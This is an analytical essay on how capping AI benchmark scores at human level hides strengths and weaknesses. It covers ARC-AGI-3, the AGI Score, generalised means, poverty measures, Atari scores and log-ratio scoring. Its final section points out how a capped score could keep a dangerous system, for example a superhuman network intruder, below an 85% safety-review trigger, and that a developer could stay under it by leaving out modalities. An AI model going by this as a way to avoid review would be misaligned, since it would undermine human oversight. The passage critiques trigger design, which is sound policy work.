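In March 2026 the highest score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Results* page gives 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September. By late November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the September model, describes the benchmark as saturated.

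The top scores depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize uses two. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. The benchmark is saturated for models that can use their own memory features, but it can still separate them under the Standard harness.

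ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores at six settings that control how much it reasons before it acts. The scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Some of this narrowing may be real, because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning may have less of it to repeat. But the scores also have little room to differ when the lowest is 96.7% and the maximum is 100%.

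Action counts show an advantage over humans that the capped score does not. With the Provider Adapter and the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. On a level where it used exactly 51.7% fewer actions, its score would be about 4.3 before the cap and 1.15 after it. The run's total score was 98.6%, which suggests a system about as good as the people it was compared with.

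ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people, or more efficiently. ARC Prize had expected people and AI to still differ in efficiency even once AI could finish the games.

ARC Prize also reports the cost of each run, so its leaderboard would distinguish Astra, which scored 99.9% for $18,817, from a model that got the same score for a tenth of the price. Action counts have a limit too, because every level has a shortest solution. Once models regularly find it on their first attempt, only harder games could show further progress.

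The two earlier versions of the benchmark have a simpler ceiling of 100%, because they score systems on the share of puzzles they solve. The results page lists ten models at exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the same ten range from 89.2% to 95.8%.

Each time, ARC Prize has responded by making a new benchmark. This fits its aim of measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, since a test can't measure that gap once AI matches people on it. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 is planned for early 2027 and will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

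The measures compare with the AGI Score as follows:

| Measure | Human reference | Where credit stops | What can still show above it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI Score | A well-educated adult, with a higher standard for some items | At the highest pass mark for each item | Raw results, if the evaluator publishes them |
| Levels of AGI | Skilled adults | At Superhuman, for outperforming everyone | Nothing in the rating itself |
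| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | Groups of experts, or the best automated system | At a statistically clear lead in every family of tasks | The size of the lead, if the evaluator reports it |
| DeepMind's 2026 framework | A sample of adults with at least a high-school education | At the best person in the sample, for each faculty | Standardised scores and response times |
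| ARC-AGI-3 | The median player among those who finished the level | At 115% for a level and 100% for a game and the total | Action counts and cost |

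## Which unlike systems receive the same total?

A capped total doesn't show how far a system exceeds the human reference or which domains it is weak in. Both omissions appear in an example with ten equally weighted domains, where a score of 1 is human level and 5 is five times human performance. Under the smooth cap, a domain adds 10 points if the system scores 1 or above, and proportionally fewer if it scores below 1.

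| Performance in the ten domains | Total with the cap | Average without the cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All at 1 | 100 | 100 |
| All at 5 | 100 | 500 |
| Nine at 5, one at 0 | 90 | 450 |
| All at 0.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Five at 5, five at 0 | 50 | 250 |
| Five at 1, five at 0 | 50 | 50 |
| All at 0.5 | 50 | 50 |

The three systems with a capped total of 50 have very different abilities. The first far outperforms people in half of the domains, the second matches people in half, and both can do nothing in the rest. The third is half as good as people in every domain.

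These ties have two causes, the cap and the averaging. The cap gives "five at 5, five at 0" the same total as "five at 1, five at 0"; without it, they would score 250 and 50. Averaging causes the tie between "five at 1, five at 0" and "all at 0.5", which remains without the cap because neither system exceeds 1 anywhere.

### Can a jagged system tie with a human-level one?

When scores are capped at human level, a system that falls short of that level in any domain gets less than 100, however strong it is elsewhere. One that is a thousand times better than people in nine domains and has no ability in the tenth gets 90. The common complaint that a jagged system can get the same total as one at human level throughout is therefore true only if the jagged system reaches human level in every domain.

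A system can also be jagged without falling below human level in any domain. One that is at 1 in nine domains and at 1,000 in the tenth scores 100. Human-level systems therefore tie at 100 with systems that are superhuman in at least one domain and below human level in none. Below 100, jagged systems tie with systems that are equally far below human level in every domain, as the table shows at 90 and 50.

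The total depends only on how far the system falls short, added up over the domains:

Total = 100 − 10 · (sum of the shortfalls below 1)

Because each domain is capped at ten points, a high total limits how low the weakest domain can score. A system with a total of 95 has lost only five points, so its weakest domain has at least five. At 99, the weakest domain has at least nine. At 90 or below, a domain can score zero, which is why the hidden amnesia that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about is possible. Khoja's forecasts for the score use a threshold of 95%, which rules out a zero in any domain.

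A system that matches people in nine of the ten domains and scores zero in the tenth gets an AGI Score of 90, a high total that can distract from the failure. A system that exceeds people in those nine domains but also scores zero in the tenth gets the same 90, because scores are capped at human level. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) is therefore only partly right to object that the AGI Score lets exceptional ability in some domains offset failure in others.

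Unlike in the ten-domain example, a system can reach 100% on the actual AGI Score without matching people at everything the test covers. It needs to pass only two subjects in each of science, social science and history to earn the full six points, so 1,144 combinations of passes and fails earn full marks.

Pass marks loosen the rule further when they are below human level, as the one for the SPACE benchmark may be.

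Pass marks also create ties. If each of the ten domains had a single pass mark at 1, the system at 0.9 in everything would get 0, the same as a system that can do nothing. It would no longer tie with "nine at 5, one at 0", which would keep its 90. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining national statistics, describes a similar loss of information above a threshold. If the threshold is 20% above the average, countries 25% and 300% above the average both count simply as "above average".

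### Without a cap, strength hides absence

Dropping the cap separates a system at 1 in every domain from one at 5 in every domain, but it creates a worse tie. A system with five domains at 2 and five at 0 scores 100, and so does one with a single domain at 10 and nine at 0. Both would get the same score as a system that matches people in every domain.

*Aggregation methods* (Caperna, 2023), a training course from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls this property of the ordinary average perfect substitutability, meaning that an equal excess in one component can offset any shortfall in another. Under the cap, a gain from 0.4 to 0.5 in one domain still offsets a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 in another, but a gain from 1 to 5 does not offset any loss.

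In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) accepts letting strength in one domain offset weakness in another when an index only describes a system, but not when a single failure is disqualifying. For example, if an AI legal assistant writes a memo citing a source nobody can find, a high mathematics score doesn't make the memo any safer to file. He also points out that equal steps on a shared scale aren't necessarily equally valuable across domains, so five times human speed at arithmetic and five times human memory may be very different achievements.

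An uncapped average also depends heavily on which people the systems are compared with. Suppose one system does 40 sums a minute and remembers 10 words, and another does 10 sums and remembers 30 words. Compared with people who manage 10 sums and 10 words, the first system averages 2.5 and the second averages 2. Compared with people who manage 20 sums and 10 words, the first averages 1.5 and the second 1.75, so their order reverses. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026), a paper on summarising computer performance, warns that ordinary averages of ratios can reverse rankings in this way, and notes that the geometric mean does not.

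### Means that punish weakness

The geometric mean multiplies the n domain results together and takes the nth root. In the example with sums and words, without a cap, it puts the fast calculator about 15% ahead against either group of people. With the cap, the gap depends on the group. Against people who manage 10 sums, both systems are at or above human level on both tasks and tie at 100. Against people who manage 20, the system with the better memory falls to 71 and the fast calculator stays at 100.

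The geometric mean multiplies the domain results, so a zero in any domain makes the whole score zero. Without a cap, however, a very high result in one domain can offset a very low, nonzero result in another. For example, a system with one domain at 10, one at 0.1 and eight at 1 scores 100.

If the total is the lowest domain score, a high score in one domain cannot make up for a low score in another. Without a cap, this total would also separate "all at 5" from "all at 1", but it would give "nine at 5, one at 1" the same 100 as "all at 1".

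With capped inputs, the rules compare as follows. The last column is Fourati's proposal, which averages over a whole family of means.

| Performance in the ten domains | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Minimum | Coherence-based measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at 1, or all at 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nine at 5, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| All at 0.9 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
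| Five at 5 or at 1, five at 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| All at 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

All three alternatives distinguish a system with a missing domain from one that is slightly weak everywhere. But neither they nor any other formula can distinguish "all at 1" from "all at 5", because the cap leaves both systems with ten scores of 1 before the formula is applied.

The choice of mean may matter less when evaluators only want a ranking. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models handle very long inputs, combines three category scores with the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. It also ranks the same 26 models by the ordinary average, the geometric mean and the minimum. Switching to the ordinary average or the geometric mean moved no model more than three places, while switching to the minimum moved models by up to seven.

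The scores can still differ a lot. A model with category scores of 90, 90 and 30 has an arithmetic mean of 70 but a harmonic mean of 54. (*ATLAS* gives the harmonic mean as 50.6, which doesn't match its own formula.) The stable ranking is also weak evidence about AGI scores, since none of the systems in that comparison had a profile like GPT-5's, which has full marks in two domains and zero in another.

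### The coherence-based measure

Fourati's measure, published in October 2025, is meant to reward balanced ability without making one weakness decisive. It starts with the generalised mean of the domain scores s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 1:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and at p = −1 the harmonic mean. It isn't defined at p = 0, where the geometric mean takes its place. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum. Fourati rejects the minimum as a measure of progress because it stays flat until the weakest domain improves. He takes the average over the range from −1 to 1 instead:

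C = ½ · ∫ Mₚ dp, with p running from −1 to 1

The results for the two models with published AGI Scores, in percent, are:

| Exponent p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (ordinary average) | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 0 |
| **Coherence-based measure** | **7** | **24** |

Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point more than the total that Hendrycks and colleagues report.

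GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because it scores zero for long-term memory storage. Fourati gets 16% by replacing every zero with a floor of one in a million, which keeps the formula from breaking down. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI models, does the same with a floor of one in a billion. Calculated from GPT-5's published domain scores, the geometric mean is 8% with a floor of one in a billion, 15% with one in a million and 39% with one in a hundred. The coherence-based measure varies less, at 22%, 23% and 36% for the same floors. A floor of one in a hundred isn't unreasonable, because Fourati describes the floor as the lowest ability a test can detect, and it is easy to imagine a test that can't detect 1% of human ability.

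The measure is also very sensitive to small gains from zero. Fourati considers a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% instead of zero for memory storage. Its AGI Score would rise by three points, while its coherence-based score would rise from about 23% to about 54%. Neither score would rise further if the successor also became a thousand times better at mathematics.

A jump that large makes sense only if memory storage holds back most of what GPT-5 can do. Fourati's reason for thinking so is that people's mental abilities depend on one another, and the weakest part of an engineered system often limits the whole. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same argument with their engine analogy. It is convincing for work that takes weeks, where a system has to remember what it did earlier. But GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing without any long-term memory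 storage, so those abilities don't seem to depend on it, at least at the level tested. How much a gap should lower the total depends partly on how AI systems work, and evidence from human intelligence alone can't settle that.

Fourati offers one check against outside results. GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to the 10% and 18% that two versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a different reasoning benchmark. This is weak support because it involves only two models, each compared with a different benchmark, and there is no reason a percentage on a set of puzzles should equal a percentage of human-level ability across ten domains.

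The strict means also work poorly for items scored by a pass mark. Fourati uses a weighted geometric mean within each domain too, and GPT-5's reasoning score drops from 70% to 19% because it failed the one-point card-sorting item. But a system can score zero on a pass-mark item by narrowly missing the mark, for example with a hallucination rate just over the limit. That zero takes four points off an ordinary average, whereas a geometric mean treats it as the complete absence of an ability.

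### What the cap loses and what the averaging loses

The Human Development Index, which ranks countries by health, education and income, has used both a cap and a geometric mean. The United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) define the index as the cube root of the product of its three components, each of which runs from 0 to 1. Benin has 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. Its index is 0.515, slightly below the ordinary average of 0.525, because the geometric mean lowers the result for a weak education score.

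It doesn't change the ceiling on income, which is $75,000 per person. Nine countries were above that in 2023, including Norway, Qatar and Switzerland, and all nine get exactly 1 for income. The index also uses the logarithm of income, which would limit the effect of great wealth even without a ceiling. Without the ceiling, a country at $150,000 would get about 1.10, so its lead would still show but could offset only a small weakness elsewhere. An AGI score could treat superhuman results in a similar way, although a large enough lead would then raise a system with a weakness to 100.

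The cap removes the size of every lead over the human reference, from the domain scores as well as from the total.

A strict mean reflects whether a system's shortfalls are concentrated or spread out, but not which abilities they affect. With equal weights, a system with no memory and an otherwise identical one with no vision get the same total under every rule in the comparison.

An average can also stay nearly the same while the scores behind it change. Reynolds analyses 32 comparisons in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. The average score typically moved by less than one percentage point, even though scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. An AGI Score could likewise stay at 57% while vision improves and reasoning declines by the same amount.

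Publishing the ten domain scores restores most of the information lost in averaging. Readers can see where a system is weak and recalculate the total with whichever mean they prefer. As Reynolds notes, however, a domain score may still hide offsetting changes within the domain. To tell "all at 1" from "all at 5", readers need the uncapped results.

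## What does a cap protect against, and how much does it hide?

An evaluator who wants to know how far a system falls short of people loses nothing important by capping scores, because the cap keeps the system's lead in some areas from offsetting its shortfalls in others. But a cap can make it impossible to tell which of several strong systems is best.

### Economists measure poverty with a cap

Poverty research has the best-developed argument for ignoring a surplus. Economists set a poverty line and measure how far people are below it, so it makes no difference whether someone above the line is comfortable or a billionaire. Sen (1976), in *Poverty*, derived a poverty measure from axioms, the properties a good measure should have. One standard axiom in this field, the *focus axiom*, requires that a poverty measure not depend on the data of people who aren't poor (Alkire and Foster, 2009,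 *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*).

A widely used family of poverty measures satisfies this axiom. *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures* (Foster, Greer and Thorbecke, 2010) reviews the family after 25 years. Its simplest useful member is the poverty gap. If z is the poverty line and y is a poor person's income, that person counts for (z − y)/z. Everyone else counts for 0, and the poverty gap is the average over the whole population.

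Suppose the poverty line is $100 a week and four people have incomes of $50, $80, $100 and $1 million. Their gaps are 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0, so the poverty gap is 0.175. It would still be 0.175 if the richest person's income rose to $1 billion.

Economists can get the same result by replacing every income above the poverty line with the line, a step that *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* calls censoring. The expression min(1, pᵢ/hᵢ) censors a domain score in the same way. If domains are weighted equally, a smooth capped composite equals 1 minus the poverty gap, where domains take the place of people and the human reference is the poverty line.

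Alkire and Foster extend the idea to people who may lack several things, such as health or education. Their *deprivation focus* axiom requires that measured poverty stay the same when a person gets more of something they already have enough of. They argue that if each thing is valuable in itself, adding them up first loses information about what a person lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues treat mental abilities in much the same way when they define AGI by breadth, so that skill in mathematics can't make up for an inability to remember.

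A capped measure can also give more weight to severe shortfalls. Foster and colleagues do this by squaring each gap before averaging. A system at human level in nine domains and at zero in the tenth has an average gap of 0.1, the same as a system at 0.9 in all ten. When the gaps are squared, the average is 0.1 for the first system and 0.01 for the second. Unlike a geometric mean, this formula works when a domain score is zero, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose an arbitrary floor.

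The poverty analogy supports a cap only for questions about shortfall. A country's poverty gap can be zero whether it has many billionaires or none. Foster and colleagues mention that researchers have adapted their formulas to study the rich, which suggests measuring a surplus separately instead of adding it to the poverty figure.

### What a cap did for Atari scores

Caps also keep a few extreme results from swamping an average. AI researchers ran into this problem when they compared game-playing systems on 57 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. For each game they calculated a human-normalised score:

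(system's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play gets 0 and the human reference gets 1, or 100%. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, also reported a version that limits each game to between 0 and 100%. They argued that it describes general performance better because it emphasises the games where a system is still below the human level. Their own system, Agent57, was the first to beat the human reference on every game:

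| System | Games above the human reference | Capped mean | Uncapped mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent57 | 57 | 100.0% | 4,766% |
| R2D2 (bandit) | 54 | 96.9% | 5,462% |
| NGU | 51 | 95.1% | 3,422% |
| MuZero | 51 | 89.9% | 5,662% |

MuZero and NGU each beat the human reference on 51 games. Their capped means imply that on the other six games, MuZero averaged about 4% of human level and NGU about 53%. Yet MuZero has the highest uncapped mean in the table because of games such as Beam Rider, where its score of 27,469% alone adds 482 percentage points to the mean.

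On another game, Venture, MuZero did no better than random play. Reaching human level there would have added less than two points to its uncapped mean. Raising its Beam Rider score by about 0.4% would have added the same amount.

Uncapped averages also give more weight to games with a lot of headroom. In Skiing, the human reference is −4,336.9, random play gets −17,098.1 and the best possible score is −3,272. A perfect run would therefore get only about 108%, which can't move the average much, while a game with a weak human reference or no practical limit on points can dominate it.

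Researchers used similar measures both before and after Agent57. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a "human-gap" that counts only the shortfall, and *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still uses the capped score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends a shortfall measure called the optimality gap, and states its assumption that improvements beyond the target aren't very important.

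Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which limits the effect of extreme results by dropping the highest and lowest quarters and averaging the rest. It has no cap at the human level, but it can miss serious failures. MuZero's six weak games are only about a tenth of the 57, so the interquartile mean would largely exclude them, while a capped mean counts all six.

A cap can hide one system's advantage when two systems are strong in different score ranges. Agarwal and colleagues compare two older systems, IQN and Rainbow, by the share of runs above each score. IQN does better at scores of at least twice the human level, and Rainbow does better below that. A measure capped at human level reflects only scores in the range where Rainbow does better.

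*Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) makes the related objection that a capped Atari score of 100% shows that a system has passed the human level but not by how much. Agent57 scores 100% but loses to MuZero when the scores are uncapped. Badia and colleagues, who developed Agent57, acknowledged that its 100% didn't mark the end of Atari research, since MuZero showed that much better average performance was possible.

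The swamping problem also affects newer benchmarks. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) collects 40 programming contests with tasks such as planning delivery routes. Nobody knows the best possible solutions, so scores can keep rising after AI systems pass the best people. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that the contest scores on one problem span four orders of magnitude. In an uncapped linear average, like the one for Atari, the top two of the 40 tasks contributed 79% of the total.

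### How often benchmarks stop separating the best systems

A cap can do harm when evaluators need to compare leading systems with one another, and many benchmarks already do this poorly. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-based benchmarks for language models and rated 29 of them as highly or very highly saturated. They calculated a saturation index from the gap between the best and fifth-best models:

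S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the expected noise, and an index near 0 means the models are clearly different. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated if its index is 0.7 or higher.

The index depends heavily on how noise is estimated. The estimate uses √n in place of a test's actual number of questions, n, to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the analysis. Suppose the best model gets 95% on a test with 10,000 questions and the fifth-best gets 93%. Treating the test as having 100 questions gives an index of about 0.70, which counts as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions, the index would be practically zero.

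When Akhtar and colleagues changed the adjustment to either extreme, the benchmarks kept a similar order, but fewer than a quarter of them stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The figure of 29 out of 60 is therefore rough.

Larger tests tended to be less saturated and older tests more saturated, though the simple trend with age wasn't statistically significant. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that saturation can be a good sign, because if the leading models all get nearly full marks on a valid test, they may have mastered the task.

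*SimGuide* (2026) gives a small example of how a test becomes less useful as models improve. It makes five comparisons between ways of describing a user's preferences to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps. The benchmark detected all five differences with Llama 3.3 70B, three with GPT-4o and two with the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *SimGuide* recommends reporting how many tasks get a perfect score alongside the average, which takes almost no effort and alerts readers to the ceiling.

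### Rescoring the same runs with and without a cap

Dong and colleagues examined whether the scoring rule could cause saturation, which Akhtar and colleagues had not tested. They took results that other researchers had released for AI agents and rescored them under different rules. Because the tasks and the agents' work stayed the same, any change in how well a benchmark separated the agents came from the scoring.

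They found that on some benchmarks the cap isn't the main problem. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix real software bugs, and each fix either passes or fails a set of tests. In September 2026, the top ten agents scored within 3.6 percentage points of one another and were statistically tied. Even together, they solved only 91% of the tasks, so they still had room to improve.

The tests were too unreliable to rank the agents. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's fixes that had passed the original tests, and this rate varied by about two points between agents. Neighbouring agents in the ranking typically differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points. Better tests or more tasks would help, but extra credit for exceptional work would not.

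To study the cap, Dong and colleagues used five benchmarks that had released a measured quantity for each run, such as a program's speed. They scored the runs in three ways:

- **Pass or fail:** a run gets full credit if it reaches the reference and none otherwise, or the benchmark's own pass-or-fail verdict where there is one.
- **Capped credit:** a run gets partial credit up to the reference and nothing extra beyond it.
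- **Credit with headroom:** a run can get extra credit for beating the reference, up to three times the credit for matching it.

They then sorted the top ten models into tiers. Going down the ranking, they started a new tier whenever a model was statistically worse than the leader of the current one. More tiers mean the benchmark can separate the best models more finely.

| Benchmark | Reference | Runs above the reference | Tiers: pass or fail | Tiers: capped | Tiers: with headroom |
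| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALE-Bench | Median human contestant | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | Reference program | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (seven models) | Expert's speedup | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | Gold medal | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's software tasks | Human tester | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | Not available |

The loss is clearest on ALE-Bench, where five models reached the median human's score on 39 of the 40 problems, so a pass-or-fail score could barely separate them. Partial credit below the human reference didn't help. When Dong and colleagues kept pass-or-fail scoring below the reference and gave extra credit only for the margin above it, the scores again separated the models into all three tiers.

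They repeated the analysis on random resamples of the tasks. Pass-or-fail scoring gave one tier every time, and credit with headroom gave at least two in 99.6% of cases. The third tier is less certain because there are only 40 tasks. ALE-Bench's official score already gives three tiers, so its users hadn't lost this information. The experiment shows what they would have lost if the designers had capped scores at the median human.

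On AlgoTune, where models make numerical programs run faster, headroom added a third tier, but the improvement was modest. A version of the saturation index for the top five models fell from 0.88 with the cap to 0.58 with headroom. It was slightly better, at 0.51, with the benchmark's official score.

Headroom didn't help on the other three benchmarks. In SWE-fficiency, where models speed up real software, more than a third of runs beat the expert, but the capped score already separated the models well. The official score separated them worst, even though it gives partial credit, because failed tasks dominate its harmonic mean. On MLE-bench, a set of data-science competitions, pass-or-fail scoring already separated the models into four tiers, and a few extreme results made the score with headroom noisier.

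METR's released data were already capped, so we can't tell from its results whether headroom would help. But only 3.7% of runs were above the reference, so the cap could not have removed much.

A cap therefore hides the most when the leading systems exceed the human reference on nearly every task, and little when their scores still differ below that reference, even if some runs far exceed it.

Dong and colleagues also ran new tests on 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents use a computer's command line. Each task measures a quantity, such as how long a database query takes, but reports only whether it met a threshold. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass or fail. On a financial optimisation task that all three passed every time, Claude Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9-fold, while the other two models' were each about 1.3-fold.

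That is strong evidence that a pass can hide a large difference on a single task. The evidence that headroom improves the overall ranking is weaker here, because each task had only three trials. Scoring with headroom separated four of the six pairs of models, compared with three under pass/fail scoring.

### Why a higher pass mark only moves the problem

When most systems pass a test, designers usually make it harder. ALE-Bench lets researchers try this without new tasks, because they can compare each contest result with any pass mark they like. Dong and colleagues split 141 models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later, and counted the tiers among the top ten in each group:

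| Scoring rule | Tiers, earlier models | Tiers, later models | Earlier models with zero on every task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass mark at the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Pass mark at the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass mark tuned to the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Capped partial credit | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Six pass marks per task | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Clipped log-ratio score | 2 | 3 | 0% |

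A pass mark at the level of the contest winner separates some of the later models, but 89% of the earlier ones score zero on everything. A model that was nearly good enough to win would score the same as one that could barely write a program. The best later models all tie under the pass mark tuned to the earlier ones.

A single pass mark distinguishes only between systems that perform near it, so raising the mark makes strong systems easier to compare and weaker ones harder to compare. Several marks per task cover a wider range of performance, and a continuous score covers the whole range.

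Designers who make a benchmark harder usually add tasks, and Dong and colleagues didn't simulate that part. Their result also comes mainly from ALE-Bench, and they had to estimate the release dates of 63 of the later models. The result was the same for the 32 later models with verifiable dates, with one tier at the median-human mark and three with the log-ratio score.

### The clipped log-ratio score

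Dong and colleagues recommend the last scoring rule in the table for positive quantities such as speed. It gives credit for performance above the human or expert reference while limiting how much any one task can contribute.

They start with the ratio x between a run's result and a baseline, because a ratio doesn't depend on the unit. They then require credit to add up when improvements multiply. If one change makes a program twice as fast and another doubles its speed again, the total speedup is 4, and its credit should be twice the credit for a speedup of 2. In general:

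f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)

The only continuous functions that satisfy this rule are multiples of the logarithm, k · log x. Choosing k so that the reference gets exactly 1 gives:

score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

Here J is the system's result, J_base is the baseline and J_ref is the reference. Scores below 0 become 0 and scores above 3 become 3. A run also gets 0 if it fails a separate validity check, so a very fast program with wrong answers still gets 0.

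Suppose the baseline is the original program, with a speedup of 1, and an expert achieves a speedup of 2:

| Speedup | Pass or fail | Capped log-ratio | Uncapped linear score | Clipped log-ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.41 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 3 |

A speedup of 4 scores log 4 / log 2, which is 2. A speedup of 16 would score 4, but the cap reduces it to 3.

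The cap matters most when the reference is barely better than the baseline. One task in SWE-fficiency has an expert speedup of only 1.001, so without a cap, a run that doubled the program's speed would score about 693 on it. Dong and colleagues exclude such tasks where they can, and treat frequent scores of 3 as a sign that the benchmark needs a stronger reference.

They describe the cap of 3 as a convention. On ALE-Bench it affects only 4% of runs, and they say that changing or removing it doesn't alter the tiers. But in their own comparison it does for the earlier models, whose top ten form two tiers with the cap and one without it.

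The clipped score is still capped, but with a higher ceiling. In the multiplication example from the AGI Score, suppose the evaluator sets the baseline at half the speed of an educated adult. A system as fast as the adult would score 1, while systems four times and a million times as fast as the adult would both score 3.

Giving credit above the reference also lets strengths make up for weaknesses again, as in the ten-domain example without a cap. Limiting that credit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A system that scores 3 on one task and 0 on two others still averages 1, the same as a system that matches the reference on all three. An evaluator who wants to track how close a system is to having no weaknesses should keep the capped total and report the score with headroom beside it.

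Dong and colleagues take the same approach to cost. Six Terminal-Bench agents tied on pass-or-fail scoring differed more than sevenfold in the amount of text they processed and produced per run. But when they combined quality and cost into one number for ALE-Bench, the result mostly ranked the models by cost, so Dong and colleagues recommend reporting the two separately.

### How far this applies to broad cognitive tests

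Most tests don't measure anything that could earn extra credit. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a measured quantity with a threshold. Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in samples of 20 to 30 from three other agent benchmarks, though with samples that small, the true share could still be 10 to 15%. A bug is either fixed or not, so to give extra credit the designer would have to change the task to something like making the software as fast as possible.

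An evaluator could add headroom to the AGI Score's speed and speech recognition items, which already measure a time or an error rate, but not to most of its knowledge and mathematics items, which are questions with right answers.

The ALE-Bench result suggests that the cap on the AGI Score will hide more as systems get full marks in more domains. By 2025, GPT-5 had full marks in two of the ten.

A log-ratio score doesn't determine how much each ability is worth, so Reynolds's warning about shared scales still applies. Dong and colleagues faced an easier version of this problem because the tasks within each of their benchmarks were similar. Their findings support measuring surplus more carefully, but they don't show how to combine surpluses across ten dissimilar mental abilities.

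Where a test has only right and wrong answers, evaluators need harder questions, which may become difficult to write. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a benchmark whose questions are most informative when their difficulty is close to the ability of the best systems. As systems improve, the useful questions require rarer experts, and the model assumes that the cost of writing them rises faster and faster. The paper uses data from micro1, a company that supplies expert labour to AI developers, to document the scarcity of such experts.

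*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) considers what happens when people can no longer reliably write questions that challenge the best systems or check the answers. It suggests checking claims of specific errors instead of complete answers. A person who can't verify a 50-page proof may still be able to judge a claim that one step doesn't follow from the previous one. In mathematics, proof-checking software can do much of the checking, but people still have to make sure the formal statement matches the problem they wanted to solve.

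## Would a trigger set on a capped score notice danger beyond the human level?

*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) gives the example of a law that requires a safety review of any system scoring above 85% on an AGI measure, and argues against relying on a single number. If the score is capped at human level, the trigger can fail in two ways. A weakness unrelated to the danger can keep a system below 85%, no matter how dangerous the system is. And once a system scores 100%, it can become far more dangerous without triggering another review.

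### How a weakness can keep a dangerous system below the threshold

A system with no long-term memory storage can score at most 90 on the AGI Score, so a few more missing points will put it below an 85% trigger. GPT-5 lacked all ten points for storage, seven for speed and six for vision. Suppose a successor gains every other missing point and also becomes better than any human expert at breaking into computer networks. Its score would be 100 − 10 − 7 − 6, or 77, and would stay at 77 even if it became ten times better at breaking into networks. Full marks in vision and three more points for speed would raise the score to 86 and set off the review, although neither change has much to do with the danger.

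Systems that handle only text have an even lower limit. They get nothing for vision or audio and at most two of the ten points for working memory, so they can score no more than 72, or 62 without long-term storage. A developer could therefore stay under an 85% trigger without cheating, by leaving out images and sound.

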